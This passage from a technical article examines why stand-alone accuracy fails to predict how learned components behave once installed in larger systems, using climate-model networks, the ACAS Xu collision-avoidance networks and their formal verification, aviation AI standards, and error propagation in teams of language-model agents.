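If g is exactly 1, the errors add up to 1 after 1,000 steps. If g is 1.01, the system amplifies errors by 1% a step, and the total exceeds 2,000 after the same number of steps. If g is 0.99, the total never reaches 0.1, because at 0.1 the system would remove as much error at each step as the module adds.

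A more accurate module helps little when g is 1.01. Halving the error per step still leaves a total of more than 1,000 and delays any given large error by only about 70 steps, but lowering g to 0.99 solves the problem.

A stand-alone test measures the 0.001 but not g, which depends partly on how the module responds to slightly wrong inputs. If a cell becomes a little too moist, one network may turn the surplus into rain, which reduces the error. Another network with the same score may add heat, which makes the air rise and draw in more moisture.

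In a real simulation, g varies from place to place, and the error cannot grow without limit. Either the model reaches impossible values and crashes, or it drifts into a wrong climate. The module's own error also changes, usually for the worse, as the simulated air becomes less like the training data. (Errors can build up in a similar way when AI agents rely on one another's answers.)

### Ten simulated years in ICON

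Sarauer and colleagues trained their network on 12 days of a simulation with 5-kilometre cells, all in the northern winter. They measured its stand-alone accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. They then ran versions with different amounts of training data and different numbers of coefficients inside ICON:

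| Training samples | Coefficients | R² | Stable running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.6735 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.6812 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.6937 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,248 | 0.7016 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.7133 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.7215 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.7328 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 1,345,560 | 0.7414 | at least 10 years |
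| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.7421 | at least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,248 | 0.7461 | at least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that stand-alone accuracy is not a good measure of stability. Their table only partly supports this, since a higher R² goes with a longer run in every case but one (the simulation with 0.7133 ran longer than the one with 0.7215). But nobody could have told from the scores alone how high an R² a stable simulation needed. Scores of 0.72 and 0.74 are close, yet the simulation with the lower score crashed in its second year and the other ran for ten years. In the simulation that crashed, the high latitudes became too cold and the tropics too warm, and both errors grew until the model failed.

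The limits the researchers put on the network's output are better evidence for their conclusion. In the example above, a rate of −4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of −3 × 10⁻⁷ would leave the cell with a negative amount of water. The network occasionally made errors like this, although the researchers had removed all such cases from its training data. The errors were too small and rare to lower R² much, but they crashed the simulation within days.

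Setting negative amounts to zero allowed the model to run for several years. With a second limit, which kept each rate within the range seen in training, it ran for the full ten years. The limits usually changed the output at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a step. Ordinary code corrects whatever the network returns, so the researchers did not have to prove anything about the network itself. Engineers have tried to produce such proofs for aircraft collision avoidance.

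Another limit, which required the total amount of water in each cell to stay the same, kept the model stable but made it put clouds at the wrong heights. The original formulas conserve water over a whole column of air, not in each cell, because rain falls from one cell into the next. Writing these limits therefore requires understanding the physics, even if nobody understands how the network works.

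The ten-year simulation with the learned component was no better overall than one with the original formulas. Clouds covered 68.5% of the globe, compared with 64.4% under the original formulas and 63.5% in observations. The simulated clouds cut the sunlight the Earth absorbs by 57.6 watts per square metre, about 7 more than observed. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the Earth's energy balance by about 4 watts per square metre. The average surface temperature was almost exactly right, but this was an easy test because the researchers had set the sea temperatures from observations. Each simulated year took 4.5 hours to run, compared with 1.5 hours under the original formulas.

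Some of the trouble probably comes from the training data. After the researchers adjusted the rest of the model, the network version matched observations in January as well as the original did, but in July its mismatch was more than twice as large. They suspect that the network fit winter conditions too closely. They could test this by adding summer data.

### A module that improved the rain

Even a more accurate module can make the whole climate model worse, because scientists usually adjust the other formulas to work with the one it replaces, and those adjustments may compensate for the old formula's errors. Levine, Mooers and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model*, found that this need not happen. They replaced the formula for deep convection, which produces tall rain clouds, in the American model CAM6, and left the other formulas as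 they were.

The new model ran stably for 15 simulated years and improved on the original. Over many tropical land areas, its rain peaked in the late afternoon, as it does in reality, instead of around midday. It also had much smaller errors in the amounts of very light and very heavy rain. The network had learned from just 40 days of a simulation with cells mostly 2 to 4 kilometres wide.

This network works on a whole column of air at once, at 49 levels. To describe how rising air transports water, it predicts the flow between neighbouring levels and leaves ordinary code to work out the change at each:

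gain at level k = flow from the level below − flow to the level above

Water that leaves one level enters the next, and the researchers set the flows at the top and bottom of the column to zero. The transport therefore can't create or destroy water, whatever the coefficients are. A mail filter that can never count familiar names as a sign of spam has the same kind of guarantee.

The ICON network treats each cell separately and has no such guarantee. Sarauer and colleagues think this may be one reason it produces too much cloud. But the two networks replace different formulas in different models, so the better result in CAM6 may have other causes.

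### Ninety models from a competition

ClimSim is a public collection of data from a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every grid cell. The model is too slow for long projections, so researchers want neural networks that imitate the small simulations. In summer 2024, a competition on the data-science site Kaggle offered $50,000 in prizes for the best imitation. About 700 teams entered, and the organisers scored them by R² on recorded data. Hundreds of teams beat the best earlier network, which used a design called U-Net.

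In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these gains would last inside a climate model. They took one design from each of the top five teams, added the U-Net, and trained all six in five ways with three random seeds each, giving 90 models. (The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting coefficients.) Even in stand-alone tests, most of the winners' lead over the U-Net disappeared once every design had the same data preparation and training settings.

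Most of the 90 models ran stably, which had been hard to achieve with networks that imitate clouds in this much detail. The failures were difficult to predict. One of the five training methods gave the networks extra inputs, including the latitude and the networks' own outputs from the two previous steps. This raised the stand-alone scores of all six designs, but the effects in the climate model varied widely:

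| Design | Usual inputs | Extra inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer (first place) | stable | crashed within ten simulated days |
| Pao Model (third place) | stable | only one of three copies finished |
| ConvNeXt (fourth place) | large, lasting temperature errors | lowest temperature error of the six |
| U-Net | stable | stable |

The earlier outputs may be part of the cause. In a stand-alone test they come from the recording and are always correct, but in the climate model they contain the network's own errors, so a network that relies on them heavily has another loop through which errors can grow. Lin and colleagues suggest a different cause for the Squeezeformer and the Pao Model. These networks can directly link any two heights in the atmosphere and may have learned links that hold only in the training data. Neither idea explains why ConvNeXt got so much better.

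The random seed also mattered. Copies of a design that differed only in their seed had almost identical stand-alone scores. Yet under one training method, one copy of the Pao Model crashed in the fourth simulated year while the other two kept running. Because of the sensitivity to starting conditions that Stein and Raidl point out, engineers cannot approve a design once and then use any copy of it. They have to test the particular set of coefficients they intend to install.

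The less dramatic errors were much easier to predict. In stand-alone tests, all six designs made the tropical air too moist near the surface and too dry higher up, especially in heavy rain. In the climate model, all of them left too little water vapour in the tropics. Six networks may therefore agree and all be wrong, probably because they learned from the same data.

The competition did bring some progress. The best of the 90 models had a temperature error 11% below the previous record, although only one, a U-Net, beat the record for moisture. But the test was fairly easy. The climate model had only 384 columns, each more than 1,200 kilometres wide at the equator, and Lin and colleagues compared the results with the detailed simulation, not with the real climate.

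### A near-perfect score that was not enough

A module can fail despite an even higher stand-alone score. Plasma is a gas of charged particles. Simulating it takes the least computation if you treat it as a fluid with a density, a velocity and a pressure, but this requires a formula for how heat flows. Jeß, Lautenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Properties and challenges of machine learning closures for ten-moment fluid models*, replaced the formula with a network. They trained it on a detailed simulation of a wave that loses energy to the particles and later regains some of it.

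The smallest network, with about 30,000 coefficients, had an R² of about 0.997, and its outputs were indistinguishable from the true values on a plot. The researchers counted a network as wrong once its average error exceeded 5% of the largest true value. In the fluid simulation, the smallest network reached that point after about 12 units of time, although the training data covered 40. The best network, with 3 million coefficients, lasted until 42.8.

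An R² of 0.74 was enough for ten years in ICON, while 0.997 was not enough for a third of the training period here. The tasks are so different that the two scores are not really comparable, and no single pass mark could work for both. Jeß and colleagues trained 110 networks and found that a lower stand-alone error usually meant a better simulation. But some networks had a lower stand-alone error than the one that performed best in the simulation. The team therefore regards a low stand-alone error as necessary but not sufficient for a good simulation.

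The simulations kept the total energy constant to within 0.0001% even when the heat flow was wrong, so checking energy conservation would not have exposed the failure. Jeß and colleagues suggest watching the entropy, a measure of disorder, which rises and falls in a regular pattern as the wave and the particles exchange energy. With the best network, this pattern broke down about when the error passed 5%. Researchers could use this check without a detailed simulation for comparison if they know what the pattern should look like.

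### Training a module in place

If stand-alone training prepares a network for the wrong conditions, researchers can train it inside the system instead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model whose flow equations allow gradients to be computed through them. Training can therefore adjust the learned parts so that the whole model better matches observations, such as satellite measurements of rain.

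This takes far more computing than stand-alone training, and most climate models were not written for it. A compromise is to train the network on recordings first and then finish training it in the system. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) describes a learned correction to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model that was trained this way. The correction improved forecasts of many quantities, most consistently in the stratosphere. It also preserved small-scale detail, whereas many learned weather models gain part of their accuracy by smoothing that detail away.

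But training a module in place changes its task. Jeß and colleagues discuss a network by Burles and others that was trained this way and learned to supply whatever heat flow gave the best overall simulation, even if that was not the true heat flow. Such a network can compensate for faults elsewhere in the simulation, so it may need retraining when someone corrects them. Like a speech recogniser trained end to end with a translator, it also no longer has a correct output of its own to be tested against.

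### A short formula instead of a network

A computer can also search for a formula that people can read. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a formula for the fraction of a grid cell covered by cloud. Their method, symbolic regression, starts with random formulas made from operations such as addition and division. It keeps the short, accurate ones, alters and combines them, and repeats. From about 600 results, the researchers chose a formula with 11 adjustable coefficients and an R² of 0.94.

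The formula adds up three terms. One depends on relative humidity and temperature, another on how humidity changes with height, and the third on the amounts of cloud water q and cloud ice i, in milligrams per kilogram of air:

third term = −1 / (q/1.47 + i/0.344 + 0.615)

These are the coefficients after a later adjustment inside ICON. A reader can see that more water or ice always makes this term less negative and so never reduces the cloud cover. A milligram of ice counts about four times as much as a milligram of water. At −16 °C and 90% humidity, with no ice and no change of humidity with height, 1.47 milligrams of cloud water gives a cloud cover of 12%, and ten times as much gives 64%.

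Faults in the equation are just as easy to find. The first term contains the square of the humidity, and a reader can work out with a little algebra that at −16 °C and below about 38% humidity, drier air makes the term larger, which is physically wrong. Finding a similar fault in a network would require a test that happened to cover the right conditions. Air that dry rarely contains cloud, and a programmer can exclude the case from the equation with one extra line of code.

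The formula was easier to read than the best network but less accurate, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with 5.5 for the network. But when the researchers adjusted their models to a different dataset, based partly on observations, the formula did better than the networks.

Two years later, the researchers put the formula into ICON, as they describe in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2025). At first the model produced far too much cloud. They then used a computer to adjust 24 coefficients, ten of them in the new formula, until the simulated climate came close to observations. This took 830 simulations, most only two days long. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the original model in the same way.

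The new formula reduced the error in cloud cover by 15% worldwide and by about 75% over the Southern Ocean, where the original model has too little cloud. The model needed no more computing power to run. A few other results, including the amount of water vapour, became slightly less accurate. The gains depended on adjusting the formula together with the rest of the model, so they don't show that someone could swap it in without that adjustment.

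Climate scientists need models that work in a warmer world, for which nobody has observations. Grundner and colleagues therefore tested their model by raising its sea temperature by 4 °C everywhere. The clouds responded much as theory and other models suggest, with higher tops and less low cloud outside the polar regions. This test only checks whether the response is plausible, but Sarauer and colleagues have not yet tested their network in a warmer climate.

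Cloud cover suits a short formula because it is a single number that depends mainly on five others. The network in CAM6 has 100 inputs and 245 outputs, and a formula for all of them would be much harder to find or read. Researchers can still replace part of a network. In *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026) found simple equations for a rainfall network's memory of how the air has changed over time, and left the rest as a network. The equations kept most of the accuracy that the memory had added, but the only in-system test so far used a toy model of the atmosphere.

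## An aircraft collision-avoidance table replaced by neural networks

A neural network that fails on board an aircraft could kill people, whereas a learned cloud component that fails crashes a simulation. Engineers therefore want to know what a network will do on every input before anyone flies with it. Researchers developed many of their methods for proving this on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn when another aircraft comes too close.

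### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice every second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Instead of writing rules for choosing the advice, its designers set penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and a computer worked out a score for each piece of advice in each situation. Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice.

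The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). The designers removed entries where the scores changed smoothly, but the table still had 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the advice had to fit on old ones, in less than about 120 megabytes.

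Researchers first tried replacing the table with a neural network in 2016. The network that Julian and colleagues describe had about 600,000 coefficients and needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its top-ranked advice differed from the table's in 2% of situations, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes. But running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous pieces of advice. Only one runs in any given situation, and together they fit in less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six layers of 45 units, or 50 in the version other researchers later analysed.

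The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the chance of a near collision was 1.85 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. One cause was a penalty the designers had added for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty made the scores jump, and networks are bad at reproducing jumps. Julian and colleagues removed it from the training data and used ordinary code to add it to the networks' output, which lowered the figure to 1.56. Another change to the training brought it to 1.45, practically the same as the table, although the system now reversed its turns slightly more often.

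The researchers could compare a network with the table at all 120 million points, and few learned modules can be checked so completely. But real aircraft fly between those points, where a network might still give strange advice.

### How a solver covers every input

A solver can also check the gaps. For example, a toy network might have one input x, the distance to an intruder in kilometres, and three rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

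h₁ = ReLU(x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

h₃ = ReLU(x + 1)

y = h₃ − 2h₁ − 0.5h₂

The system advises a turn if y is positive. The property to prove is that y is positive for every distance from 0 to 2 kilometres.

The solver can start with the range of each unit. Over these distances, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and h₃ lies between 1 and 3. The worst combination would give y = 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the ranges alone prove nothing. But h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1, because one is zero whenever the other is positive. The solver therefore splits the problem in two:

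- If x is between 1 and 2, then h₁ = x − 1 and h₂ = 0, so y = (x + 1) − 2(x − 1) = 3 − x, which is at least 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 − x, so y = (x + 1) − 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 1.5x, which is at least 0.5.

In each case y is a straight line, so checking its two ends is enough. This proves the property for every distance in the region, including untested ones. If the property had been that y is always above 0.6, the second case would have produced a counterexample, x = 0.

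Three units can be on or off in eight combinations. Here h₃ is always on and the other two are never on together, which leaves two cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The solver at first allows a unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch, and it splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. The researchers found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, the solver could often work out from their ranges whether the others were on or off.

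### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. The table shows seven of them, with the two about an intruder straight ahead in one row:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
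| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in similar situations | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| Strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | no answer | ran out of time |
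| After a weak left turn, with a large height difference, only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

The other three properties each concerned a single network, and Reluplex proved them in 50, 28 and 6 hours.

The refutations had different causes. In the 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could rank as the worst advice because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the property they had written was at fault. The last refutation listed exposed a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the collision-avoidance table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown signs of the error, and the team planned to retrain the network.

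Reluplex's proofs also rely on rounded numbers, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues tracked the rounding error but could not guarantee that it never led to a wrong answer.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

ACAS Xu is now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the thirteen competing programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of the questions.

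The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million coefficients, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. But each property concerns only small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. The range of inputs covered can affect the difficulty of a proof as much as the size of the network does. In one of Katz and colleagues' tests, Reluplex took six seconds to show that an ACAS Xu network's advice stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01, and four hours when the limit was 0.1.

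The type of network matters too. Two small vision transformers, which use attention steps like those in language models, have at most 76,000 coefficients, yet the winner proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This is hard to believe, since ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. A false proof could also easily go unnoticed here, because the people who set these questions had removed the cases with known counterexamples. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi's language model, has more than 7,000 times as many coefficients as the largest network in the competition.

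Verifiers are complicated programs with faults of their own. The winner gave one wrong answer, and the program in fourth place gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, although two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, the way mathematicians already check AI-written proofs.

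A solver needs a description of the region of inputs it must check. This is easy to write for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is much harder for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, because nobody can write a formula for every image the camera might take two metres left of the centre line. Researchers avoided this problem by placing a second network in front of the controller. It generates a camera image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. The solver can then treat the pair as one network with four inputs, and nine programs settled all 60 questions about it. The proofs apply only to images the second network can generate, so their value depends on how closely those images resemble real ones.

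### Collisions that the properties did not rule out

None of the ten ACAS Xu properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. One guarantees advice to turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but not that the turn will be early enough or that the next piece of advice won't undo it. Each piece of advice affects the next input and determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

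Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the whole loop safe. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that responds to commands immediately, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other at the same height.

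Bak and Tran's method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach a network. This limits the number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on every one. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each group, second by second, to find the earlier situations from which the networks' advice would have led there. If no sequence leading to a collision starts with the aircraft outside the system's range of 18.5 kilometres, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the researchers replay it without rounding to see whether the original networks also lead to a collision.

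The search did find failures, usually in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow drone. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. Starting the turn earlier might fix this, although the networks would probably need retraining for a longer range.

In a more worrying case, an intruder was catching up from behind while the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned the drone back into that path. In a third case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. If they are right, the fault lies in how the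 designers represented the angle as a number, and a proof about any one region of inputs could easily miss it.

Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran considered only drones flying at 305 to 366 metres per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. At 294 metres per second, they found another collision in the original system.

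The proof covers only the rounded version, so a drone would need the same rounding built in. But the method requires no knowledge of a network's internals, so it works for any type or size of network, as long as there are few enough input combinations to list them all. The rounded networks also behave like a large lookup table, which they were meant to replace, but they need far less memory.

Bak and Tran's results show that the system could cause a collision, but not that replacing the table made it more dangerous. Although the paper's title attributes the danger to the compression, they did not run the original table through the same encounters. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the table also allowed near collisions, about as often as the final networks.

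Solvers can now prove some properties of whole loops, at least in small systems. For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, researchers combined the controller, the equations of motion and a certificate into a single network. The certificate is a learned function that marks some states as safe. The solver must show that no marked state breaks the safety limits and that no step leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. If so, a system that starts in a marked state stays within the limits for any number of steps. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs settled all twelve of these questions, proving six and refuting six. The systems had two to six variables, and the combined networks had at most about 4,000 coefficients.

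### What testing alone can show

If nobody can write down the right property, engineers may have to rely on tests. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e⁻ʳⁿ. After n hours with no failure, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which such a good result would have had only a 5% chance:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

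Regulators want crash-causing failures in large airliners to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take 340 years. If one failure occurs in n hours of testing, the bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly, should start the test again.

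Testing works well for less demanding targets. Confirming a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred copies could complete in about four months.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that no practical amount of black-box testing can establish the failure rates that aviation needs. They also argued that the obvious shortcuts fail. For example, some engineers estimate reliability from how quickly bugs become rarer as testers fix them, but this method would still require far too much testing time.

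Another shortcut is to have two teams write separate programs for the same task. If each program fails once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Confirming the 32,000-hour rate for each program would take about 96,000 hours of testing, or eleven years on one computer, which is feasible with more computers. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of one program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Measuring how often two programs fail together would again take 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software, but the six network designs in the climate competition also shared errors, and Mobileye's two perception systems may too.

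The 3/n bound also applies only to the kind of encounters tested. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, and about seven ended in collision. A test of 1.5 million encounters, the number researchers had used to evaluate an early version, would have had a 93% chance of finding no collisions. The testers could then have correctly said that fewer than two in a million such encounters end in collision. But a drone that often flies slowly near fast aircraft might collide much more frequently.

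### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, developers trace code back to written requirements and test it against them. This does not work for a trained coefficient, because no requirement specifies its value. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 report from the engineering standards body SAE International, examined why existing standards are not reliable for machine learning and what a new one would need to address.

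SAE and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September that year. The notice describes it as a process standard, meaning it covers how developers should build and check a learned component, which is a different kind of assurance from a proof about every input.

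In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's list of documents, gives June 2027 as the target for both a supporting guide and a paper on gaps in how the standard covers reinforcement learning. The first version therefore probably won't fully cover systems that learn by trial and error.

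The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its approach has four parts: an analysis of how far people can trust the system, assurance of the learned component, attention to the people who work with it, and measures against the remaining risk. Developers also have to define the conditions in which the component will operate, so a reused module like the Ariane 5's would have to be checked again.

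*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA wants AI systems to be "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". "Operationally understandable" seems to mean that pilots and controllers can make sense of a system's behaviour, which does not require anyone to interpret its coefficients. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. At a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting the first as a proposal, along with a draft third edition of its AI guidance.

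Proofs can still be part of the evidence. In 2023 EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using proofs for learned components. Collins also supplied the verification competition with three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within a set range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs. Seven programs in the 2026 competition settled all 62 questions about these networks.

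## Teams of AI agents with and without a proof checker

A solver can prove facts about a small collision-avoidance network, but nobody can prove that a language model with a trillion coefficients will write a correct contract or program. Companies let teams of language models do such work anyway. Each **agent** in a team is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and passes its results to other agents as text. People can read everything the agents pass to each other, unlike FlexOlmo's vectors. But they cannot predict what an agent will write or follow how it got there, so their trust in the team has to depend on what happens to a wrong result after an agent passes it on.

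### Errors along a chain

Suppose a team processes a company's contracts. One agent reads a contract, the next picks out the payment dates, another converts them to the company's calendar, and so on. If each of n steps is right with probability p, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, the final result is right with probability

pⁿ

If each step is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), a chain of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time and a chain of 100 steps 37%. For a 100-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

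A fairly good check after each step has the same effect. Suppose the check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent tries again whenever an error is caught. Out of 1,000 attempts, 990 are right, 9 are wrong and caught, and 1 is wrong and gets through. About 1 accepted result in 991 is wrong, so the 100-step chain succeeds 90% of the time with the same agents as before.

### One agent against four kinds of team

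In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total amount of text to work with. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a last step joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks what comes back. A hybrid team also has a coordinator, but its other agents can talk to each other.

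| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error factor is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents (on 63% of tasks, compared with 53%). The factor by itself did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for the other measurements. The success rates are better evidence that unchecked errors do damage, since every team in which agents could question each other's work did clearly better than the independent one.

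Those teams still did no better on average than one agent, and took several times as many turns. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see.

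The fixed budget explains much of this. It averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each one can do too little reasoning, but this applies to teams with a fixed budget. The team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 had dozens of agents and wrote billions of tokens.

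### Votes and shared mistakes

Engineers can also give the same task to several modules and take the majority answer. If three modules are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the three always err together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the second and third modules add nothing.

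A majority vote can fail to improve accuracy even when modules don't copy each other. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and every module gets them right, while each module has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard question right. Each module is then right 90% of the time overall. A majority of three also has a 50% chance on each hard question, so the vote is right 90% of the time too.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment shows how large this effect can be in ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 130 times expected if their failures had been independent.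 On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when the computer rounds.

Language models have much more in common than those students did, since they learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and questions with four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs,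 which suggests that better models may not make voting safer.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Large question sets contain some wrong answer keys, and good models will agree on those questions because they are right. That would also make accurate models look more alike than they are.

Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. With independent errors, the vote would have been right on 95% even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

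### How a proof checker works

None of this matters much if a program can reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such programs exist in mathematics, and the best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the **kernel** checks every step.

For example, suppose someone wants to prove that n + n is even for every whole number n. Lean needs an exact definition, such as that m is even if there is a whole number k with

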